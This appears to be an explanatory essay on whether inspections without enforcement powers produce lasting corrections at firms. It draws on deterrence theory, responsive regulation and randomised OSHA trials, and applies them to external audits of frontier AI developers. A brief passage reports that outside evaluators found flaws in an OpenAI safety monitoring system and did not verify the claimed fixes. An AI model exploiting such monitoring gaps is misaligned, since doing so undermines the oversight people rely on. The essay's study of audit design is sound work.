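# Inspection without enforcement powers: whether it lastingly improves firms, and what audits of AI developers would need

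## What inspection without enforcement powers is, and how lasting improvement is measured

Inspection without enforcement powers is the examination of a firm by an outside body that can look, report and advise but cannot fine the firm, order it to change or shut it down. Researchers who study regulation have long asked whether such inspection improves firms and whether the improvement lasts after the inspectors leave. The question now matters for companies that build advanced AI. On 3 December 2026, six of the companies behind a White House accord on AI (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), so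 it gives an auditor who finds a serious fault no penalty to threaten. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

### The basic terms

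An inspection is an outside body's examination of a firm's premises, records or systems against a standard. For example, an inspector checking a warehouse against a fire code might see pallets stacked against a fire exit. When the inspector records this specific shortcoming, it becomes a finding. When the firm moves the pallets, that is remediation. An inspection is also an audit if it ends in a stated conclusion on whether the firm's claims or controls meet given criteria, such as a signed statement that the warehouse does or does not meet the code. None of this requires any authority over the warehouse. Enforcement powers are the legal authority to order changes, impose penalties, restrict what the firm does or withdraw its permission to operate.

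Other writers define these terms differently. In *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014), the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, limits "inspections" to checks by authorised officials. It uses "enforcement" for everything a state does to promote compliance, including guidance, and "enforcement actions" for the narrower set of warnings, improvement notices, fines and prosecutions. Under these definitions, a visit just to hand out guidance counts as enforcement, so a government report's claim that "enforcement" works may cover more than penalties and formal orders.

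Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest set of definitions for AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for private auditors of the leading developers. They distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true (such as how much computing power went into training a model), from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit in their sense includes both, and the auditor sees confidential material. They do not expect auditing to replace regulation, and they say that it needs meaningful standards which companies have strong incentives to meet. The difficulty is how to create those incentives when the auditor has no enforcement powers.

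### Four arrangements

Inspectors differ most in what can happen to a firm that ignores them. At one end of the range, inspectors give advice only, and a firm can ignore it without consequence. For example, the owner of a small workshop invites a safety consultant to look round, and the consultant leaves a list of hazards and tells nobody else.

A hotel guide is an example of inspection with a published report. Its inspector stays a night, and the guide prints a rating. The guide cannot close the hotel, but its readers can book elsewhere.

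Lifts in British workplaces are subject to inspection with referral. The engineer who examines a lift cannot fine the building's owner, but if the engineer finds a defect that threatens serious injury, they must send the report to a public safety authority, which can act on it. The authority is a backstop, meaning a second body or rule that can impose consequences when the inspector cannot.

Some inspection bodies can punish firms themselves. For example, a restaurant inspector may be able to close a kitchen the same day. When such a body works mainly through advice, dialogue and agreed corrections, and rarely uses sanctions, its approach is called consultative supervision. This can feel much like a visit from a consultant, but the body can still impose a sanction if talking fails.

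Access to a firm is separate from power over it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with its own risk staff. Such researchers are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of employees. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks.

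The comparison with bank examiners is fair about how close the assessors are to the company, but not about what they can do. A bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it keeps a contractual right to redact material in narrow categories defined in advance. The arrangement is therefore inspection with a published report and unusually good access.

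### No penalty this time, or no penalty ever

A restaurant inspector who finds a clean kitchen imposes no penalty, while a hotel guide's inspector can never impose one. A researcher who codes both visits as "inspection without penalty" treats two very different situations as the same, because only the restaurant owner has reason to worry that the next visit might end in a penalty.

Much of the evidence on inspection comes from workplace safety, where inspections that end without a penalty are easily confused with inspections by bodies that cannot impose one. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research institute, summarises a systematic review led by its scientist Emile Tompa as giving moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect on injuries. The review covered inspections by regulatory agencies that could have issued a citation but did not, so this finding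 does not establish whether inspectors without enforcement powers reduce injuries. Consultative visits are closer to inspection without such powers, and Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) assessed them separately in *Policy Can Improve Occupational Health and Safety*.

Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, pooled results from twelve publications on inspections and injuries. Their table lists the intervention as "penalty inspection" for three of the twelve and as various other inspections for the rest, including coal-mine visits, safety reviews of trucking companies and inspections after an accident. The pooled average may fairly show whether labour inspection as governments practise it is associated with fewer injuries, but it cannot separate the effect of inspection itself from the effect of the threat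 of enforcement. Schubert and colleagues also asked accident insurers for reports on their inspections, but the insurers supplied none, on data protection grounds, so every result in the review concerns government authorities.

Firms that escape a penalty also differ from those that are penalised. Some had nothing wrong and so had little to improve, and comparing them with penalised firms makes penalties look more effective than they are. Others fixed their problems as soon as the inspector wrote to them. Schubert and colleagues suggest that orders or fines may be necessary only for companies that do not respond to the letter after an inspection. If so, penalties fall on the most stubborn firms, and the same comparison makes penalties look less effective than they are. Nobody can tell from the averages alone which of these opposing biases is larger.

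### What researchers count

Studies of inspection use three kinds of outcome. The first, and the quickest to collect, is the share of findings closed, meaning those that the firm has reported, or the inspector has marked, as corrected. The second is compliance scores, which record how far the firm meets the rules at a given visit. The third is harm itself, such as injuries and deaths in workplace studies or emissions in environmental ones. The Institute for Work & Health calls injuries, illnesses and fatalities final outcomes and compliance an intermediate one. Tompa's first review, in 2007, covered only final outcomes, and the later one covered both.

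Harm is the outcome that matters, but it is hard to measure. As the OECD points out in a later toolkit for assessing inspectorates, inspectors neither prepare food nor eat it. Producers, distributors and consumers all affect whether anyone falls ill, so it is hard to tell how much inspectors contributed to a rise or fall in food poisoning. Some harms are also slow to appear. Schubert and colleagues think an inspection is unlikely to reduce compensation claims for muscle and joint disorders within a year or two, because these disorders often take long to develop. Closures and scores are popular measures because they have neither problem.

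Both can rise while harm stays the same, most simply when a firm fixes a problem only for the duration of the inspector's visit. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (Mischke et al., 2013) found that workers support enforcement but doubt that inspections are effective, partly because firms can mislead the inspector with temporary fixes.

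Even an honest repair may not reduce injuries if the standard does not cover what hurts people. A warehouse may clear every fire exit and still injure staff who lift badly loaded crates. For this reason, some American studies in Schubert and colleagues' table count injuries that relate to safety standards separately from those that do not. Some standards are also easier to check than others. Tompa observes that anyone can see whether a workplace obeys a smoking ban, while compliance with an ergonomic standard may be much harder to judge. A score made up mostly of items that are easy to check will tend to improve first on those items, regardless of how much of the danger they account for.

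Violations can also move from one place to another. Schubert and colleagues describe a study of American companies that had broken safety rules in one state. Afterwards, the companies committed fewer violations in that state but more in others, so an inspector who looked only at the first state would have concluded that they had improved.

Schubert and colleagues pooled five publications on compliance and twelve on injuries, with no publication in both groups. Their averages therefore do not show whether the workplaces that obeyed more rules were the ones that became safer. It would help if researchers routinely tracked compliance and harm in the same firms.

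### Counting what lasts

A lasting improvement is a correction, or a fall in harm, that is still present at a later check the firm did not prepare for. The last condition matters most, since a firm that knows the date can fix a problem temporarily just before the check.

A hypothetical case shows how much this measure can differ from the usual one. An inspector records 40 findings at a factory. Over the following months, the factory closes 30 and reports a closure rate of 75%. The inspector then returns unannounced and finds that 12 of the 30 have reopened, which leaves 18 corrections in place. For example, a guard is off its machine again, and a training log is no longer being kept.

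Lasting-fix rate = (findings closed − findings reopened) ÷ all findings = (30 − 12) ÷ 40 = 45%

The same figure comes from multiplying the closure rate by the share of closures that held (0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45). A firm can therefore close fewer findings and still achieve more lasting fixes, if more of its closures hold. Suppose a second factory also starts with 40 findings and closes only 20, by rebuilding the machines so that the guards cannot come off. None of the 20 reopens. Its closure rate is 50%, lower than the first factory's 75%, but its lasting-fix rate is higher, at 50% compared with 45%.

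The figure means little without the time between visits, because a correction that holds for six weeks may not hold for two years. A missing label also counts the same as a missing guard, so a careful inspector would report serious findings separately. Nor does the figure prove that the inspection caused the repair. In two of the studies that Schubert and colleagues reviewed, uninspected firms improved too. To attribute repairs to the inspection, a researcher needs a comparison group and, ideally, a count of harm as well as repairs.

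AI companies' public statements so far tend to report that problems were fixed without showing that anyone outside the company checked. After METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reviewed an internal monitoring system at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the company told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The two groups said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI may well have fixed everything, but outsiders have only the company's report that it did.

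### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Brundage and colleagues limit the term to developers of general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They include companies that substantially extend an existing frontier model as well as those that train one from scratch. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model is not a frontier developer.

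Many of these developers have a safety framework, a published set of rules for assessing severe risks and for what the company will do at given thresholds. For example, a rule might commit the company to withhold any model that could give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon until specified safeguards are working. California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, and Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

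A framework gives an auditor something definite to check, but the company under audit wrote it and can usually revise it. A developer that has missed its own deadline for a safeguard can resolve the finding and raise its compliance score by either building the safeguard or moving the deadline. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors test companies against applicable regulations and industry best practice as well as their own policies, which makes it harder to resolve a finding by moving a deadline.

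Audit findings can also go out of date faster for an AI developer than for a factory. A machine guard will probably still be in place a few days after an inspection, but developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, that the conclusion lapse when those assumptions fail, and that a new review follow a major release or a serious incident. An unannounced annual check might be adequate for a factory, but an AI auditor on that schedule could end up testing a correction to a model that the company no longer runs.

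## Why a firm would or would not correct what an inspector finds

A firm that receives an inspector's findings has to decide which are worth paying to correct. Economists, sociologists and political scientists explain that decision differently, and their explanations diverge most when the inspector cannot impose a penalty.

### The expected penalty

The economic explanation began with crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Offenders in his model have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. Heyes (1998) gives the version that economists usually apply to firms. A firm that cares only about profit and is indifferent to risk will obey a rule if obeying costs no more than the penalty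 multiplied by the chance of detection. An inspector has to turn up before noticing anything, so the chance of detection has two parts:

Comply if: cost of complying ≤ chance of inspection × chance that the inspector notices × penalty

Suppose a factory must keep its air filters working, which costs $200,000 a year in parts and labour. Inspectors visit one factory in ten each year and notice neglected filters 80% of the time. The fine is $500,000.

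Expected penalty = 0.10 × 0.80 × $500,000 = $40,000 a year

A factory that neglects its filters therefore gains a net $160,000 a year on average. To change that, the inspectorate could visit half of all factories each year instead of a tenth, or the legislature could raise the fine to $2.5 million. Either change would raise the expected penalty to $200,000. Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, applies the same reasoning to American minimum-wage and overtime law. Most firms that break it pay relatively small penalties, so the law can deter them only if they think detection is very likely.

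Raising fines looks cheaper than hiring more inspectors. Becker's analysis favours very rare detection with very heavy punishment if offenders are neutral or averse to risk. He notes that people with experience of the courts tend to believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, but in his model this is true only of offenders who like taking risks. He also warns that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) shows that a higher expected sanction need not increase compliance if firms can opt out of the regulated activity or the authorities sometimes make mistakes.

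An inspector without enforcement powers cannot impose a penalty, so the expected penalty in the formula is zero however often the inspector visits. Under the formula, these visits give the factory no reason to spend money on its filters. If firms do make expensive corrections after such visits, they must have a reason that the formula leaves out.

The formula also depends on what managers expect rather than on what has happened to them. A factory that no inspector has ever visited may maintain its filters because an inspector might come. This is general deterrence, the effect of possible inspection or punishment on firms that have experienced neither. Specific deterrence, the effect of an inspection or penalty on the firm that received it, is harder to derive from the formula. A manager who already knew the odds learns nothing about them from a visit, so the visit should change the manager's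 behaviour only if it changes the odds for next time.

### Harrington's two groups

Firms seem to obey environmental rules more than the formula implies. The economist Winston Harrington surveyed American evidence in 1988 and found that compliance was quite high even though inspections were infrequent and fines rare. He explained this by arguing that a firm's odds of inspection change after a visit. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) restates his model, in which the authority inspects one group of firms lightly and another closely, based on their past record. A firm that fails an inspection moves into the closely watched group and can leave only by passing inspections there.

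Suppose the factory with the neglected filters fails an inspection and moves to a group with a 90% chance of a visit each year.

Expected penalty in the watched group = 0.90 × 0.80 × $500,000 = $360,000 a year

This is more than the $200,000 the filters cost, so the factory now maintains them. Passing an inspection also gives it a chance of returning to the lightly inspected group. Friesen notes that, because of this reward, a firm may comply even when compliance costs more than the current expected penalty.

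High compliance can coexist with small fines. Suppose the authority releases a watched factory after one clean inspection in fifty. Each year, a factory in the ordinary group has an 8% chance of moving to the watched group (0.10 × 0.80), and a watched factory has a 1.8% chance of moving back (0.90 × 0.02). In the long run, the factory spends about 82% of its years under close watch with its filters working. It pays fines only in the other 18%, and these average about $7,300 a year over the whole period, less than 4% of what compliance costs. In Harrington's own version, the authority does not fine firms in the ordinary group at all, so this factory would never pay a fine.

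The model gives much less reason to expect lasting improvement. The factory neglects its filters until an inspector catches it, maintains them while the authority is watching, and neglects them again once the authority releases it from the watched group. Anyone who checked it only during the watched years would think it had reformed. Friesen adds that sorting firms into groups has no advantage if the authority wants every firm to comply all the time, because being moved to the watched group doesn't threaten a firm that always complies.

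Economists disagree about how much the model explains. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argues that Harrington's results depend heavily on his assumptions that all firms are identical and that the authority knows their compliance costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory, where participants moved between two groups with different inspection odds and fines. Participants responded, but less sharply than the model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation of the same facts, in which the authority overlooks some violations to win better compliance on others. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) mention a further explanation from outside economics, that social norms and company culture encourage compliance. A high compliance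 rate is consistent with all of these explanations, so it cannot show which is right.

Under Harrington's model, an inspector who cannot fine anyone could still be useful. If the inspector's report can put a firm on the watch list of another body that can impose penalties, the report has the same effect as a failed inspection in the model. Without the threat of those penalties, a closely watched firm loses little beyond staff time.

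### Advice with sanctions behind it

Researchers who spent time with inspectors described firms' dealings with them as much more than a risk of being fined. Bardach and Kagan (1982), quoted in Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), argue that an inspector who enforces every regulation to the letter may miss more serious dangers that the rules don't cover and will antagonise the firm. Hawkins (1984) found that pollution officials decided how to respond to a violation by considering how wilful it was, whether it was likely to happen again and how the firm had behaved in the past. A cooperative inspector can overlook a trivial breach and, in return, get the firm to make a correction that no rule requires.

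Scholz asked why firms do not take advantage of such an inspector. He treats the relationship as a game in which the firm chooses whether to comply or evade and the agency chooses whether to be flexible or strict. The table gives his illustrative payoffs for one year. He based them on two Californian pollution cases he had investigated, and used hypothetical figures where the cases provided none.

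| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million; pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; pollution falls by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; pollution falls by 75 tons |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, then whatever the other does, evading saves the firm $1 million and being strict gains the agency 25 tons. They end up in a legal fight that costs the firm $3 million and removes 75 tons. Both would prefer to cooperate, which would cost the firm $2 million and remove 100 tons. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

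The result can change if the agency and the firm keep meeting. Scholz has the agency play tit for tat. It starts out flexible, turns strict in the round after the firm evades, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies. The firm's choice then depends on how much it cares about the future, measured by *w*, the value today of a dollar in the next round. Scholz puts *w* at 0.8 for a typical industrial corporation of the time.

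Cost of always complying = $2 million ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $10 million

Cost of always evading = $1 million + 0.8 × $3 million ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $13 million

Complying costs the firm less here, and with these payoffs it remains the firm's best strategy as long as *w* is above 0.5. However, *w* falls if the agency takes longer to find out what the firm has done. Scholz calculates that it drops to 0.64 if a round lasts two years instead of one. The same arithmetic gives 0.51 for three years and 0.41 for four, and 0.41 is too low to sustain cooperation. Frequency of contact varied widely between the American inspectorates that Bardach and Kagan compared. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while the federal food processing and storage inspectors had one for every 77.

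An inspector without enforcement powers can only play the flexible column of the table. In every round, complying then costs the firm $2 million and evading costs it $1 million, so evading is cheaper however often the two meet. Scholz's cooperation is friendlier than Becker's deterrence, but it depends just as much on the inspector being able to impose a sanction.

The best-known policy proposal built on this idea is the enforcement pyramid in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator starts with persuasion at the broad base, where most cases should end. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up through increasingly severe sanctions, using each less often than the one below. For a nursing home, the most severe sanction might be the loss of its licence. The regulator can move back down when the firm cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite expect regulators to be able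 to "speak more softly when they are perceived as carrying big sticks".

Their case for starting with advice does not depend on firms being calculating. After interviewing executives and watching inspections in several industries, Braithwaite concluded that the same manager might act for profit on one occasion and from a sense of responsibility on another. Starting with punishment insults managers who meant to comply, while never punishing invites the others to cheat. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Chester Bowles, who worked in American price control during the Second World War and reckoned that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to the 5% was credible. *Building Better Compliance* doubts that these numbers, which are one official's impression, could hold for all industries, rules and periods, particularly where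 rules are costly and violations hard to detect.

### Objections to the pyramid

An inspector who depends on a firm's goodwill may come to share the firm's view, which is known as capture. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the conditions that allow cooperation also allow capture and corruption. They propose giving citizen associations a formal role in the process, so that somebody other than the firm and the inspector is watching. A firm can also fool an honest inspector. Many of the OSHA inspectors Bardach and Kagan interviewed recalled at least one firm that had exploited the relaxed inspections it had earned by cooperating.

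The larger difficulty is that regulators may not move up the enforcement pyramid. Escalation takes staff, lawyers and political support, and political support can change quickly. By Ayres and Braithwaite's count, OSHA imposed no civil penalties of more than $100,000 under Presidents Nixon and Ford, four under Carter, none in Reagan's first term and 57 in his second. A firm that ignored an OSHA inspector's advice in 1983 had little reason to fear a large fine, even though the agency still had the legal power to impose one. In Britain, according to Good Jobs First's *A Perilous Gap* (2024), 57% of the entries in a database of regulatory violations carry no monetary penalty. Good Jobs First connects this with light-touch policy and cuts to agency budgets. The figure alone doesn't show that regulators are failing to escalate, because a pyramid that worked as intended would also resolve most cases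 near the base, through persuasion and warnings.

Tit for tat also requires the regulator to leave compliant firms alone, but Scholz observes that agencies under public pressure after a well-publicised disaster tend to crack down on every firm. Firms that expect this have less reason to cooperate beforehand. Ayres and Braithwaite also concede that if a regulator will deal with a firm only once, starting with persuasion lets a purely profit-seeking firm cheat without penalty.

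Rechtschaffen (2000) would keep deterrence as the basis of environmental enforcement and add help with compliance and mandatory disclosure. He disagrees with Ayres and Braithwaite about whether the regulator should start by threatening penalties or by offering advice, but neither side proposes relying on advice alone.

### Reasons to act when there is no penalty

Still, Ayres and Braithwaite report that where nursing home inspectors never prosecuted, profit-making homes frequently agreed to do costly things, which a pure theory of penalties cannot easily explain. Managers said they agreed because the law required it, or because they thought the inspector was right about what was best for residents. Agreeing to do something is weaker evidence than doing it, especially with the inspector and a researcher in the room, and Ayres and Braithwaite observe that people tend to show their best side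 during an inspection. But these agreements are a reason to look for motives other than fear of a fine.

A sense of duty is one reason a firm would correct what an inspector finds. Improvements that rest on duty should last for years, but give way when money is short or the management changes. Some of the nursing homes Braithwaite studied, many of them run by churches and charities, tried to give the best care they could afford. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that in a financial crisis such a home may fall below an acceptable standard.

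Sometimes the firm did not know about the problem. An inspector who points out that a solvent is toxic, or that a cheaper process produces less waste, gives the manager a reason to change that does not depend on the inspector's powers. If the change is cheap or pays for itself, the firm should make it soon and keep it, since the reason still applies after the inspector leaves. Later visits should achieve less, because the firm has less left to learn. Information will do little about a hazard that the firm already understands and has decided is too expensive to remove.

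An inspection can also make managers pay attention to a problem they already knew about. For a few weeks before and after the visit, somebody checks the training logs and walks the factory floor. Then a large order arrives or a machine breaks down, and the checking stops. If inspections work by drawing attention, compliance should rise around each visit and fall between visits, and the tenth visit should produce about as large a rise as the second. Scholz's account of company routines suggests one way the effect could last longer. Firms handle complicated rules through standing procedures, which they review only occasionally. If managers use the visit to rewrite a procedure, the new version may last for the same reason the old one did.

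Reputation matters only if people outside the firm can learn of the findings. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives at large corporations that had been through publicity crises over alleged wrongdoing. Few feared serious damage to profits, and such damage was not widespread, but they cared deeply about the firm's good name for its own sake. A published report should therefore lead to faster corrections than a private one, mainly on the items that the public can see and understand. The pressure from a single report should weaken as the news gets old, but publishing a new report every year should sustain it.

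Insurers, customers and courts can penalize a firm when the inspector cannot. Suppose the factory's insurer reads the inspector's report and adds $250,000 a year to the premium until the filters work. Maintaining them costs $200,000, so the factory maintains them, as the deterrence formula would predict with the insurer's charge in place of a fine. A large customer can have the same effect by making a clean report a condition of its contract. A written finding may also help an injured worker prove in court that the managers knew of a danger. These pressures depend on the report reaching the outsider, and they should last as long as the outsider keeps checking. They also give the firm a reason to keep findings out of writing or to choose a less observant inspector.

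### Machines and habits

How long a correction lasts should also depend on what kind it is. If a factory replaces a dangerous press with a safer one, the new press will still be there when managers have forgotten the inspection. If workers must instead lock the power off before clearing a jam, somebody has to do it every day, and a busy worker would like to save the few seconds it takes. If managers pay attention for only a month after the inspection, the firm may buy the press but not maintain the habit of locking the power off.

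Friesen's version of Harrington's model also distinguishes one-off costs from recurring ones. It assumes that the firm has already bought the equipment it needs and must decide each period whether to pay the running costs. Because those costs recur, the firm complies while it is watched and relapses afterwards. If compliance required only a one-off purchase, a single spell in the watched group could be enough to correct the firm permanently. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* proposes that authorities consider whether a firm has adopted cleaner technology, as well as its record, when they decide how closely to watch it.

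Many corrections depend both on equipment and on how staff routinely use it. In one of Scholz's Californian cases, the firm that had fought the agency installed the smallest scrubber (a device that removes pollutants from exhaust gas) that the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency. An inspector who checked only that the scrubber was there would have recorded the problem as corrected.

### Predictions that evidence can test

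The clearest test of whether penalties are all that matter is how much firms spend on corrections after a visit from an inspector who has no enforcement powers and no enforcement agency to fall back on. If penalties are all that matter, firms should make only the corrections that cost almost nothing or pay for themselves. If such visits regularly led firms to make expensive corrections, duty, reputation or some other motive would have to be part of the explanation.

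Another test is whether uninspected firms improve. Deterrence should make them improve when the chance of inspection or the size of the penalty rises. New information and managerial attention should mostly affect inspected firms, unless the advice spreads through a trade association or a shared supplier. To separate the effect of reputation from these other explanations, a researcher could give some firms a private report and publish the reports on others. Any difference between the two groups should then come only from reputation or from outsiders, such as insurers, who read the published reports.

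Later checks should show whether problems corrected through habit return sooner than those corrected with equipment. If both return at the same rate, fading attention is probably not the main cause, and deliberate evasion becomes more likely. Harrington's model also predicts that a firm will relapse soon after the authority stops watching it closely. If the firm has changed its standing procedures, as Scholz's account allows, the improvement should last after close monitoring ends.

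When a correction lasts while inspections continue, it is hard to tell why. A firm may keep a guard on a machine because its workers now think the guard is necessary, or because its manager expects the inspector to return. To distinguish these reasons, a researcher needs firms that no longer expect another visit. Such firms are hard to identify because inspectorates rarely announce that they will not return.

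## Randomised trials of inspections

Inspectors often visit a firm because it has just had an accident or a complaint. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress, explains that this misleads researchers in two ways. Inspections look harmful because these workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. They can also look helpful, since injury rates usually fall soon after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector comes. A randomised trial avoids both errors by choosing at random which firms to inspect.

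Random selection does not remove the inspector's powers, however. If an agency can fine every firm in an industry and visits some at random, the firms it skips still know they could be inspected. General deterrence affects both groups and largely cancels out of the comparison. The comparison therefore mostly measures the effect of the visit on the firms that received it, including any penalty, advice or attention that came with it.

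### Safety inspectors who can fine

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had no inspection. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%, relative to the comparison firms. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well, are −0.177 to −0.021 for injuries and −0.513 to −0.083 for costs. These appear to be on a logarithmic scale, which would make them falls of about 2% to 16% and 8% to 40%.

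The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make firms record injuries more fully, which can look like a rise in injuries. Levine told Congress there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* compares firms that Cal/OSHA randomly selected for inspection with firms matched to them by industry, region and size. The researchers had to use matching because they did not know the pool Cal/OSHA had drawn from, so the study is not strictly a randomised trial. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Labor's review classes it as well-conducted but non-experimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate.

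These inspectors could also issue citations, so the study tested enforcement, as Levine says, and not inspection or consultation alone. He suggests that compliance could have risen because firms fixed a cited violation or learned something from the inspector, or because the visit made them more aware of safety. An inspector without enforcement powers could still provide information and raise awareness, but nobody knows how much of the 9.4% came from either.

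The same three researchers later studied a lottery at OSHA, the federal agency. Each year OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates, and when a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software picked some at random. A firm did not learn it was on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced. If the inspector found violations, OSHA issued a citation, and typically a fine, a few weeks later, according to the online appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*.

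Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supported the work, reports the result of the main analysis in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The researchers had specified this analysis in advance. Among 13,251 workplaces, those that the lottery chose had 3% fewer injuries causing days off work, averaged over the year of the draw and the next three. The p-value was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This means that if inspections did nothing, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100.

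The 3% understates what a visit does. Over those four years OSHA inspected only 78% of the workplaces it had drawn, and it inspected 24% of the others as well. A rough correction divides the difference in injuries by the difference in inspections:

3% ÷ (0.78 − 0.24) ≈ 5.6% fewer serious injuries per inspection

This is only approximate, because OSHA mostly reached the second group later, leaving less time for an effect to show. Arnold Ventures adjusts only for the chosen workplaces that OSHA never visited, and gets 4%. The published estimate, in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), is that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer per workplace. The longer period probably explains part of the gap.

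After a comprehensive inspection, OSHA took a workplace off its target list for two years, or three years from 2009 onwards. In Harrington's model, a firm that fails an inspection can expect closer watching, but under OSHA's rule it could expect fewer targeted visits for a while. A manager who knew the rule and cared only about fines should have taken less care. Injuries fell anyway, which suggests that managers had learned something or had bought equipment that stayed in place.

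This evidence is weak. Managers may not have known the rule, and a complaint or an accident could still lead to an inspection. OSHA could also fine a firm for failing to correct a hazard, so some of the corrections may have been compulsory.

### A warning with no visit

In 2011 OSHA began a trial that partly separated the effect of a warning letter from the effect of an inspection. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) describes the trial, which covered 2,520 worksites. OSHA planned to send one group a letter saying that their injury rates were unusually high, send a second group the same letter followed by an inspector, and leave a control group alone. The letter suggested ways to improve safety and mentioned a free, confidential advice service, but it also warned that an inspection might follow.

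OSHA then arranged inspections of all the groups in later years to see what had changed. Inspectors found at least one violation at 75.1% of the worksites in the letter group, compared with 73.5% of their controls, and at 65.6% of the worksites assigned both a letter and an inspection, compared with 65.1% of their controls. The confidence interval for the combined effect of letter and inspection ran from a fall of 7.4 percentage points to a rise of 8.4. Injury rates in the combined group were 7.4% lower than among its controls, but this interval also included no effect, running from 24.7% lower to 9.9% higher. The letter alone reduced injury rates by an estimated 0.8%.

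An unannounced return visit comes close to the test that defines lasting improvement, and the earlier inspection made no visible difference to the share of worksites with a violation at that visit. However, this measure misses partial improvement, since a firm that corrects nine problems out of ten still counts as a violator. Inspectors found fewer violations per worksite in the group assigned an inspection, 2.92 against 3.61. This difference was not statistically significant either, and Peto and colleagues treat it as exploratory because they had not chosen the measure in advance.

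Several problems could have hidden an effect. OSHA's website named the control worksites as recipients of the letter, although the agency said it had not sent them one. Inspectors reached only 73% of the worksites assigned to them. The government also cancelled the survey that was to supply the injury figures, so the researchers had injury data for only 572 of the 1,265 worksites in the inspection comparison. Earlier studies had suggested that an inspection reduces injuries by a little over 3%, and the trial had no realistic chance of detecting an effect that small. The trial's interval also includes the 9.4% from California, so the two results don't conflict.

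However, *Evaluation of the OSHA On-site Consultation Program (OSC)* (Juras, Honnef and colleagues, 2015) found preliminary evidence that the letters increased requests for the free consultation service among small and medium-sized firms. If that finding holds up, some of the demand for voluntary advice comes from firms just warned by an agency with enforcement powers, and a purely advisory inspectorate could not count on that demand.

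### When more visits achieve little

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the rate of inspection at a random set of plants. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to the research network J-PAL. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that the treated plants became more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but increased their compliance only slightly.

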